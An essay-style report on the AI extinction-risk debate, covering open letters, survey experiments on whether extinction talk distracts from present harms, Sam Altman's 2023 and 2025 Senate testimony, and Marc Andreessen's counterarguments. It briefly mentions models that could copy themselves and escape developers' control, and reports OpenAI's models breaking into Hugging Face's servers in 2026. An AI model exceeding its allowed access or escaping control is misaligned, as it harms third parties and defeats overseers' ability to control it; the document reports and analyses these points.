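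The extinction statement was short enough to quote in a speech, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it in full to the European Parliament in September 2023. She then proposed a global panel on AI's risks and benefits, modelled on the one that assesses climate science for governments (von der Leyen, 2023). Three days earlier, she had told G20 leaders that "even the makers and inventors of AI" were asking for regulation (von der Leyen, 2023, *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20*). The word "even" suggests that the chief executives' names were useful to her because a call for rules is more striking when it comes from people who would have to obey them.

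Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, quoted the same sentence in an October speech (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He placed the loss of human control among "the most unlikely but extreme cases", and LBC reported that he assured people they need not lose sleep over it for now.

A week later Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), it would focus on misuse, such as a terrorist using AI to plan a biological attack, and on loss of control over advanced systems. The government left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to other international and domestic processes. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concluded in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that the summit and his conversation with Musk afterwards had moved long-term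 risks to the front of the discussion.

It is hard to show that either letter changed a policy, because politicians quote what suits their plans and the European Commission had proposed the AI Act well before 2023. But the Commission's president and the British prime minister could cite hundreds of experts when they spoke about human extinction in formal speeches.

### The superintelligence statement of 2025

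The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025 with a much stronger demand. In a 30-word statement, it called for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed. So did the Virgin founder Richard Branson, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and political opponents such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama. By 2026 the institute had counted more than 134,000 signatures.

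Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who had all signed the extinction statement, did not sign this one, and neither did Musk or Mark Zuckerberg. Their absence is unsurprising. CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban* described the statement as aimed squarely at companies such as Google, OpenAI and Meta that were racing to build the technology. A chief executive could agree that extinction was a global priority and carry on as before, but would have to explain support for a prohibition to investors.

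In the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), Russell presented the demand as milder than it sounds. He said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Medicines regulators do something similar when they keep a drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe. But the 2025 statement would forbid development itself and also require strong public support, whereas a drug company may develop a drug while it gathers the evidence and does not need strong public support for each new one.

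In July 2026 Amodei did sign *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement in which more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Like the extinction statement, it required no company to stop its current work. By then companies were also using open letters for their own campaigns. Four days earlier, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI behind a letter in favour of open models.

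### The case that extinction talk is a distraction

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published the best-known reply to the pause letter within days. They had written about the dangers of large language models in a 2021 paper known as *Stochastic Parrots*, which the institute cited in support of the letter's first sentence. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023), they argued that the harms of AI are already here and come from what people and companies choose to do with it. They wrote that companies take artists' work for profit, that the workers who filter the systems' outputs suffer trauma, and that migrants face "digital border walls".

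Gebru and her colleagues thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" directs concern towards an imagined future and away from people whom AI is hurting now. They thought it also makes the machine seem responsible, when responsibility lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders". For example, a bank whose software wrongly refuses loans to people from one district may escape blame more easily if customers think of the software as a mind with its own intentions. Gebru and her colleagues wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do, and they wanted the people most affected to have a say.

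Other critics added a political explanation. *Nature* argued in a June 2023 editorial that doomsday talk encourages countries to race each other, weakens calls for regulation and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly discussion of the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". If this is right, an executive might welcome a debate about extinction because nobody can sue a company over a catastrophe that has not happened.

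Gebru and her colleagues overstated their case against the pause letter when they wrote that it addressed none of the ongoing harms. In the letter, the institute asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda and automate away jobs, and called for legal liability for harm caused by AI. It also called for watermarks to identify synthetic media, a measure the four researchers supported. The letter does not contain the word "extinction". The objection applies better to the May statement, which does not mention present harms. However, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, discussed them in the press release and said governments should deal with both present harms and the risk of extinction.

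Present and future dangers may also be harder to separate than either side tends to assume. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work the institute had also cited, told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to increase existential risks. Her research concerned how existing systems could affect decisions about nuclear war and climate change.

### Testing the objection on 10,800 people

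If warnings about extinction distract people from present harms, people who have just read such warnings should care less about those harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this prediction in three online survey experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They found all the participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

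The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic risk to humanity. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened.

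The table gives the average difference between people who had read the catastrophic headlines and the control group. A P value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, some will appear significant by chance.

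| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
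| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised people's estimates of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven effects for immediate harm were positive, though only the one from February was significant. If the distraction objection were right, these effects would be negative.

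The exception came in May, when people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger study in June found no such drop, but it did not exactly repeat the May study. Half of the May sample was British, and each person in it rated only one statement of each type, while participants in June rated them all. The drop was probably due to chance, but a critic could reasonably ask for another study before dismissing it.

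In every group, participants in the June study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, but they rated the impact of both about equally. Taken literally, this means that a catastrophe for humanity would matter no more than biased decisions or lost jobs, so some participants may not have taken the catastrophic scenarios seriously. That would fit the claim in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) that campaigns built around existential risk have failed to mobilise the public for long. If people find extinction hard to imagine, warnings about it are unlikely to distract them from threats to their jobs.

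The experiments have other limits. Participants read a few headlines in one sitting, whereas newspaper readers in 2023 saw such warnings for months. The ratings also did not measure how people would divide limited time or money between risks, since a participant could give both bias and extinction nine out of ten. The headlines differed in subject, so the results cannot show whether a warning from Musk distracts people more than the same warning from Hinton.

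### The objection in premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, approached the objection as philosophers. They drew on *Nature*'s editorial, Gebru's public remarks and a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad, and reconstructed the argument as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate on future systems.
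2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from addressing those harms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt both premises. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success explains both the increase and the fear. Executives were powerful in policy debates long before anyone worried about superintelligence, and in industries such as tobacco they used that power to play down risks. As for politicians, California's governor signed several bills against deepfakes but vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risks.

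They dispute the second premise, arguing that attention to one risk need not reduce attention to another. They cite evidence Grunewald collected in 2023 that Google searches for AI ethics had held steady or grown, and that AI ethics organisations had kept their funding. They concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend its money on cleaning the training data, which may do little to prevent a loss of control. Overall, they find the objection "largely unsupported".

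Risto Uuk, one of the seven philosophers and social scientists behind the analysis, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. This is a reason to check their examples carefully, and the examples don't fully support their conclusion. California's deepfake laws show that legislators still dealt with present harms, but they don't show whether legislators would have done more if nobody had been talking about extinction. Steady searches for AI ethics are inconclusive for the same reason, since interest might have risen faster without that talk.

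The reconstruction also omits half of what Gebru and her colleagues argued, which is that talk of digital minds shifts blame from companies to machines. That claim doesn't depend on attention being limited. The bank in the earlier example could escape blame even if newspapers covered its software every day. Hoes and Gilardi did not test that claim either, because they asked how serious the harms were, not who was responsible for them.

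### From readers to agendas

An experiment on individuals can't settle how the warnings affect institutions' agendas. A parliamentary committee with time for only one witness might have to choose between a chief executive on superintelligence and a content moderator on working conditions. If it chooses the chief executive, the moderator goes unheard, even if voters remain as worried about working conditions as before. Editors make the same kind of choice when they fill a front page. To measure the effect, researchers would need to count hearings, articles and grants over several years and estimate what the totals would have been without the warnings.

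The Bletchley summit is the clearest case of such a choice. It had room for about 100 participants, and the British government excluded discrimination, misinformation and automation from its main focus. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said this risked overlooking many other important harms, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. Swoboda and colleagues consider the focus normal for an international meeting, and point out that climate summits put global warming ahead of habitat loss. Their comparison explains the choice, but in making it they accept that the organisers put some problems ahead of others.

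Even so, participants at the summit discussed the subjects the government had excluded. The UK government's summary reports substantive discussion of AI's effects on wider society, which some participants suggested might themselves be an urgent threat to democracy and human rights. One roundtable, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, covered crime, elections and global inequality. The roundtable's summary (UK government, 2023) describes the threat that existing AI poses to democracy as "existential".

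## Sam Altman before the US Senate and the question of self-interest

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before he signed the statement on extinction, Sam Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee to require companies like OpenAI to obtain a licence for their most powerful models. In May 2025 the chair of another Senate committee asked him how harmful it would be to require AI developers to get government approval in advance, and he said it "would be disastrous". Some listeners had suspected from the start that his request for regulation was meant to help OpenAI. His later answer makes it easier to believe that he was looking after the company, though it casts doubt on the idea that he planned to do so through licensing.

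### The testimony of 2023

Altman had been president of Y Combinator, a startup investor, but senators wanted to hear from him because of ChatGPT, then six months old, and his warnings about AI. In the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, tells Altman that he was invited because he had been constructive about AI's pitfalls as well as its promise. Blumenthal had just played a recording of a clone of his voice reading an opening statement that ChatGPT had written.

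In the short run, Altman seemed most worried about manipulation. He expected models to persuade people in one-on-one conversations, and an election was due the following year. He also thought GPT-4 would entirely automate some jobs, though he was confident that better ones would replace them. He worried that more capable models might help someone create a new biological agent, or copy themselves and escape their developers' control.

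Altman was much less specific about the worst case. Blumenthal quoted Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who was testifying beside him, remarked that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not told the senators what was. Altman then said, without mentioning extinction, that he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways.

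Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which two or three rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any project above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. He also wanted models to pass safety tests before release, such as a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape, with independent auditors checking the results. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest threshold to write into law was the amount of computation used to build a model, though he would have preferred one based on abilities, such as changing people's beliefs or helping to design a pathogen.

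The licence Altman proposed would have placed little burden on OpenAI at first. When Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that anyone could design a licensing scheme for such a vast technology, Altman agreed that the models available then did not need one. He wanted licensing to apply as developers approached AGI, which he said might take a long time.

Altman was vaguer about rules that might have cost OpenAI money immediately. When asked about legal liability, he said he did not yet know the right answer. Senator Marsha Blackburn asked him to promise not to train models on musicians' work without their consent, and he talked instead about making sure that artists benefited. He rejected the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute had called for in March, arguing that developers should decide when to stop based on safety tests rather than a fixed schedule. He added that OpenAI was not training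 GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months.

The senators received Altman warmly. Dick Durbin called the hearing historic and said he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". GeekWire (2023) noted that earlier technology leaders had not gone to Congress to encourage oversight. Lindsey Graham got Altman to agree that a new federal AI agency should be able to put a company out of business. The law firm Pillsbury named Durbin, Graham, Cory Booker and Peter Welch as supporters of such an agency. When John Kennedy asked whether he made a lot of money, Altman replied that he was paid enough for health insurance and had "no equity in OpenAI".

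Christina Montgomery of IBM thought the government should regulate particular uses of AI, such as hiring or elections, through existing agencies. Graham interrupted her repeatedly and said he could not understand how she could oppose a new agency. Altman had asked for more regulation than IBM and received more goodwill, at no immediate cost to his company. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Creator Wants an AI Regulatory Agency and That’ll Totally Work* (2023) called his performance a charm offensive on behalf of light-handed laws.

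Blumenthal had considered that possibility. He had heard many industries say they favoured rules and then oppose every one proposed, but he thought the willingness this time was "genuine and authentic". Marcus, who was otherwise severe about OpenAI, said that Altman's sincerity about his fears was obvious to someone sitting next to him. They may both have been right, but Altman could still change his mind as regulation became more likely.

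### The testimony of 2025

The hearing of 8 May 2025, titled *Winning the AI Race* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025), had a different purpose. The committee's chair, Ted Cruz, opened by saying that America had to beat China. He dismissed audits and risk assessments as the work of busybodies. He later asked the witnesses, who included Altman and executives of Microsoft and two companies that supply computing power, what would happen if America copied the European Union with a "heavy handed" system of prior approval. Altman gave his one-word verdict in reply.

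Altman was also wary of milder measures. Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement agency, needed to set standards for AI. The other three witnesses said yes. Altman said he did not think this was needed, though it could be helpful. He told Senator Cynthia Lummis that complying with fifty different sets of state rules would slow OpenAI down, and that he would accept a single, light-touch federal framework.

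The two testimonies conflict, though less than the word "disastrous" suggests. Cruz had mentioned Europe in his question, while the licence Altman proposed in 2023 would have covered only the most capable models. Altman also told Senator Brian Schatz that self-regulation was not enough. He explained that "as I have learned more about how the world works", he had become more afraid of rules that go too far. He had already raised his concern about China in 2023, when he warned Welch that an agency might slow American companies and let China get ahead. But a licence is a form of prior approval, and so is a test that a model must pass before release. When Cruz asked about prior approval, Altman did not make an exception for the most powerful systems, the only ones he had wanted licensed.

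Altman's AGI forecast makes his change of position on licensing harder to explain. In 2023 he argued for licensing because AGI was approaching. In his prepared statement in 2025, he wrote that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. By his own reasoning, licensing had become more urgent.

*Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (Goldman, 2025) reported that references to safety were notably absent, though Altman had mentioned it dozens of times in 2023. His prepared statement does contain a short passage on safety, which says that AGI would bring new risks and could not reach its potential unless it was safe, and that OpenAI tested its models relentlessly. Altman then predicted that the good would outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude".

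OpenAI had changed as well. ChatGPT had more than 500 million users a week, and the company was building data centres as part of a $500 billion project called Stargate. Goldman reported that half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by the summer of 2024, and that nearly a fifth of OpenAI's employees now worked in sales. While arguing that American companies had to win on products, Altman admitted to "talking my book a little bit", a trader's phrase for recommending what one already owns. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, thought the session marked a notable shift in posture.

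### The charge of regulatory capture

With Altman present at the 2023 hearing, two people raised the danger of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they should restrain. Marcus warned of rules that look impressive, change nothing and burden small companies so heavily that only the big ones survive. Senator Josh Hawley said agencies usually end up controlled by the people they are supposed to watch. He suggested letting anyone harmed by AI sue the company responsible, since it is harder for a company to capture every court in the country than one agency.

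The first accusation against Altman and other executives who warn of disaster is that their warnings are advertising. A company that says its product might one day overpower humanity is also telling investors and customers that the product is extraordinarily powerful. People tend to take a warning about superintelligence as a sign of very good engineering, whereas an aircraft maker would gain nothing by announcing that its planes might crash, because a crash suggests bad engineering.

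The argument continues that once the public is alarmed, legislators write rules that only large companies can afford to follow. If a licence cost $10 million in tests, lawyers and paperwork, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it. A startup that had raised $20 million would spend half its money before selling anything.

Altman told Welch that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that startups and open-source projects, which publish their models for anyone to use, should have room to work. This exemption weakens the charge of self-interest but does not remove it, because a startup would need a licence just as its models became good enough to compete with OpenAI's best. When Booker asked whether it was dangerous for a few companies to dominate, Altman said it was, but he also saw an advantage in a regulator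 having fewer companies to watch.

Finally, frightened legislators need help from people who understand the technology, and those people mostly work for the companies. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Ossoff asked Altman to suggest which technologies the law should cover, and Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run the new agency. Altman replied that he loved his current job but offered to recommend other people and to send a list of safety tests. Blumenthal mentioned that he and Altman had already talked in private. He also predicted that without enough money and scientific expertise, a new agency would be helpless against companies whose scientists could "run circles around" it.

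This last part of the charge has the most evidence behind it. It doesn't depend on Altman's motives, because even an honest expert who helps write the rules for his own industry can overlook problems an outsider would notice. Senators can reduce this risk by hearing from people with no financial stake in the industry. Although Marcus had founded AI companies himself, he recommended this when he asked for independent scientists to examine models before release.

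### What Lovely found

The other parts of the charge imply that warnings are good for business. If so, the people with the most money at stake should be issuing them. The journalist Garrison Lovely tested this in late 2024 in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, which collected public statements about extinction by the leaders of the largest technology companies. At the time, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms. Musk was the only current head of a Big Tech company who had explicitly said that AI might cause human extinction. Most of the others dismissed the idea, avoided it or talked about AI's benefits. Nvidia's value had risen about eightfold in two years, to $3.4 trillion, while its chief executive said he had never worried about the technology.

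This is good evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy but weaker evidence about OpenAI, because technology companies don't all profit from the same things. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to build a model, so it would lose customers if a licence kept builders out. The same licence might protect OpenAI from competitors. A reader's comment under Lovely's piece quotes a paper, *Open (For Business)*, that makes a similar point about Microsoft, whose subsidiary GitHub and partner OpenAI each took the position that suited it. GitHub, which depends on open-source software, argued against regulating it, while OpenAI argued that models above a certain threshold should not be open.

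Lovely's argument from dates is stronger. Altman published his sentence about the greatest threat to humanity in February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI was formally founded and more than seven years before it released ChatGPT, so he can hardly have been advertising its products. However, he was already an investor in startups. That June, while helping to set up OpenAI, he joked that AI would probably end the world but there would be great companies in the meantime. Lovely thinks what founders said a decade ago is close to what they believed. An employee of a leading AI company told him much the same after discussing it privately with the people concerned.

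Altman's warnings also became milder as OpenAI had more to sell, whereas one would expect more of them if they had been a sales technique. In November 2023 he told an interviewer that he did not think everyone was going to go extinct, and in a September 2024 essay the only drawback he named was disruption to jobs. Lovely attributes the change to pressure from investors, lawyers and, above all, the prospect of regulation, but allows that Altman may have changed his mind as he saw how the technology developed.

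Warnings about AI can also hurt the companies that build it. According to Cade Metz's account of a 2014 dinner with Musk, which Lovely quotes, Mark Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. The 2023 hearing suggests that he had reason to worry. After the witnesses described the dangers, Graham talked about taking away their licences and Hawley asked how IBM would like a $100 billion lawsuit.

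### How far a self-interested statement should move a listener

Knowing that a speaker has an interest is not enough to decide how much to believe. A listener also needs to judge how much more likely the speaker is to make the statement if it is true than if it is false. The relation is a form of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the statement if true ÷ chance of the statement if false)

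Suppose that before the hearing, a listener thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that advanced AI is dangerous enough to need licensing. A chief executive then says that it does need licensing. The percentages in the table are invented, but they show how much the speaker's incentives matter.

| What the warning does for the speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Ratio | Listener's estimate afterwards |
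|---|---|---|---|---|
| It pays whether or not it is true | 80% | 80% | 1 | 20% |
| It pays a little, but a false alarm would be embarrassing | 80% | 40% | 2 | 33% |
| It costs the speaker customers and invites lawsuits | 30% | 3% | 10 | 71% |

In the top row, the executive would issue the warning whether or not the danger were real, so it is not evidence either way and the estimate stays at 20%. In the bottom row, the warning goes against the speaker's interest. Few executives would issue it even if the danger were real, but hardly any would if it were not. The odds of danger therefore rise from 1:4 to 10:4, a probability of about 71%. The listener has no reason to go below 20% in either case, because a self-interested warning is not evidence of safety, even if it is worthless as evidence of danger.

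Altman's 2023 testimony probably belongs between the top two rows. It won him the goodwill of a Senate subcommittee, and the licensing he asked for was years away. His 2015 writing deserves more weight because he had less to gain from it.

The same test applies to reassurance. A company that would have to apply for approval has an obvious reason to call the requirement disastrous. Suppose it would say this 95% of the time if the claim were true and 85% of the time if it were false. A listener who had put the chance of disaster at 20% should then raise it only to about 22%. Critics who discount Altman's warnings because of his position should also discount his answer to Cruz and the optimistic forecasts of the executives in Lovely's survey.

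The calculation covers only how much a listener should trust someone's word. If an executive publishes a test in which a model copies itself to another computer, other people can repeat the test, and the executive's motives matter much less. Altman offered the senators very little evidence of this kind in either year, so they had to rely mainly on his word.

### Lobbying and elections

A company's lobbying also shows what it wants. A month after Altman asked the Senate for stricter rules in 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had urged European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently "high risk" under the AI Act, a label that brings heavy obligations. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying in the United States rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024.

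California's SB 1047, which Musk supported in August 2024, would have turned some of Altman's ideas into law, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government, not the states, should regulate frontier AI, which is consistent with Altman's request for a national agency. But nine months later, he warned the Senate Commerce Committee against prior approval at the national level as well.

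This record counts against the simplest version of the capture theory, because a company that wanted a licence as a barrier against competitors would have kept asking for one, and OpenAI stopped. A more ordinary self-interest fits better, because Altman supported strict rules while they were distant and opposed them once legislators might pass them. But he might have done the same if he had sincerely come to think the rules were dangerous, and his testimony alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

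By then other people in the industry were putting money into elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC that started with more than $100 million. A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. The group wanted a single national framework instead of separate state laws, a position similar to the one Altman had described to Lummis. Meta also set up its own campaign groups.

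Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, organised the opposition. Their group, Public First, backed candidates from both parties who favoured AI safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, the group's political arm.

Anthropic's gift is better evidence of conviction than a speech, because it cost $20 million and supported rules that Anthropic would have to obey. But the gift wasn't purely against Anthropic's interest, since the company sells its models partly on their reputation for safety and may find new rules easier to meet than its competitors would. Brockman's money went to the side that wanted fewer obligations for OpenAI, so it is weak evidence of whether those obligations are a bad idea.

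## Marc Andreessen and the executives who reject the warnings

On 6 June 2023, a week after hundreds of scientists and executives signed the statement on extinction, the investor Marc Andreessen published an essay on his firm's website arguing that AI would not destroy the world and might save it. According to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. In October he published a fiercer manifesto.

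Andreessen had been well known in the industry for thirty years. He co-created Mosaic, one of the first web browsers, and co-founded Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The interviewer in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* dated his role as a public intellectual to a 2011 essay, *Why Software Is Eating the World*. He could also speak on his firm's podcast, The a16z Show, as he did in *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023). By October, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was listening to him and planned to have him as a star guest at his next forum on AI, according to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023).

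### The record of past technology

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) starts from research showing that more intelligent people tend to do better at almost everything, from school and work to health and raising children. He argues that without the medicine, engineering and law that human intelligence produced, people would still be subsistence farmers in mud huts. He thinks AI can add to that intelligence, so he expects it to improve everything that intelligence has improved. He imagines a tireless tutor for every child and a research partner for every scientist.

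Andreessen adds that fears about new technology have a poor record, and that electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet each set off a moral panic. He concedes that many technologies have had bad results and that a panic can start from a legitimate concern.

The best evidence for his optimism is in the second text. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value, while everyone else gets the rest. This is a good answer to people who think that innovation mainly enriches innovators. It has little bearing on catastrophe, because it describes how people divide the gains when there are gains.

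The historical record is less reassuring about extinction than Andreessen believes. Suppose a historian lists 100 important technologies, none of which ended humanity. If each had carried a 3% chance of doing so, there would still have been about a one in twenty chance of humanity surviving all 100, so the list cannot rule out a risk of that size. Any historian able to write such a list would also find no extinctions on it, since nobody would be left to record one. And the list is evidence about AI only if AI resembles the technologies on it, which the two sides dispute.

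Andreessen's most careful argument is about jobs. He says that machines make goods cheaper, customers spend what they save on other things, and new industries hire people to supply those things. In his view, people who expect mass unemployment wrongly assume that there is a fixed amount of work to share between people and machines. He points out that in late 2019, after decades of predictions that machines would take people's jobs, the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before.

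That evidence comes from machines that replaced only some kinds of labour. For a machine that can replace all of it, the manifesto relies on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others. The principle implies that people would still find something to sell, but it does not determine the price. If a machine can do a clerk's work for a dollar an hour, the clerk cannot charge much more. Andreessen also expects prices to fall almost to zero, which would help people afford anything machines can make but would help less with land or rent.

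### Whether a machine can want anything

Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argues that billions of years of evolution shaped animals to fight for survival, while AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. In his view, it will not come alive "any more than your toaster will".

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, gave much the same reason in a *New Yorker* profile that November, which Lovely quotes. The journalist Stephen Witt had got chills from a video of a robot that seemed to recognise its own hands. Huang said he knew how the robot worked, "so there's nothing there", and compared it to a microwave oven.

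Andreessen's argument is a useful correction to films in which a computer becomes conscious and hates people. Intelligence alone is no reason to expect a machine to fear death or seek territory as an animal does. But the better-known warnings don't depend on either. In Norbert Wiener's example, a machine running a bottle factory bankrupts its owner whether or not it has desires. Andreessen has shown at most that "want" is the wrong word. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, the company had to deal with the same problem whether or not it described the models as wanting to break in.

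When Andreessen says that people control AI, he assumes part of what he set out to prove. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, noticed that its description of AI changes to suit the argument. Andreessen calls the AI tutor "infinitely compassionate" when he describes AI's benefits, but treats AI as a computer program like any other when he dismisses its dangers. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he still thought Andreessen had failed to answer the warnings.

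In the same profile, Huang was less relaxed when he took questions from an audience. He acted out a runaway AI pressing buttons and said that no AI should be able to learn without "a human in the loop".

Andreessen's complaint that the warners' position is unscientific is harder for them to answer. He asks what observation would prove it wrong, and how anyone would know that the danger was getting close. "You can't prove it won't happen" does not answer him, but some warners have offered something better, such as the self-copying test that Altman described to senators. Andreessen's own central belief does worse by this standard. He writes in the manifesto that there is no material problem that more technology cannot solve. No observation could refute that, because someone can always say that the technology to solve a given problem has not arrived yet.

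### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen explains why people want AI regulated with a model that the economist Bruce Yandle proposed in 1983. When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink was ruining society, and bootleggers profited because it shut down their legal competitors. In Andreessen's view, the Baptists of the AI debate are people who sincerely fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept out startups and open-source projects.

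Andreessen argues that the bootleggers usually win, even when the Baptists are right. After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers wanted to break up banks that were too big to fail. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, but by his account the big banks took over the process, and they are now much larger. His warning about how rules get written is serious, and Gary Marcus had given the Senate a similar one three weeks earlier. But the example is incomplete evidence. The banks might have grown without the Act, and their size does not show whether it achieved the reformers' other goal of preventing another crisis. The model also fits OpenAI badly, since Altman soon stopped asking for a licence.

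Andreessen says that attacking people's motives is not enough and promises to judge the arguments on their merits, but then he calls worry about AI risk a cult and says safety researchers are "paid to be doomers". He treats Eliezer Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes on data centres as typical of people who warn about AI, though the thousands who signed the pause letter asked for a halt of six months. His point about pay has some merit, since a few donors finance much of the field.

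Andreessen has a financial interest too. He wants large companies, startups and open-source developers to build AI as fast as they can, with no regulatory barriers to open source. He invests in such companies for a living, and his firm later helped fund a group that campaigns against state AI laws. He applies the term "bootleggers" only to people who stand to profit from regulation, but opponents of regulation can also have a financial motive.

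### The price of waiting

In the manifesto's most quoted passage, Andreessen argues on moral grounds that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because he believes AI will find cures and prevent accidents. He calls deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented "a form of murder". His example of excessive caution is nuclear power. President Nixon proposed in 1973 that the United States build 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000. Andreessen says the country never did so because of the precautionary principle, the rule that an innovation should wait until its safety is clear.

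Delay does have harms, and neither open letter of 2023 quantified them. If AI would cure a disease that kills 100,000 people a year, stopping work for a year would lead to 100,000 deaths. Fortune (2023) asked about the lives that AI might end, and objected that hardly anyone was calling for a slowdown of AI in medicine. With eight billion people alive, a year's delay that led to 100,000 deaths would still save more lives on average than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 80,000. If AI would save ten million people a year, the delay would have to reduce the chance by more than 1 in 800.

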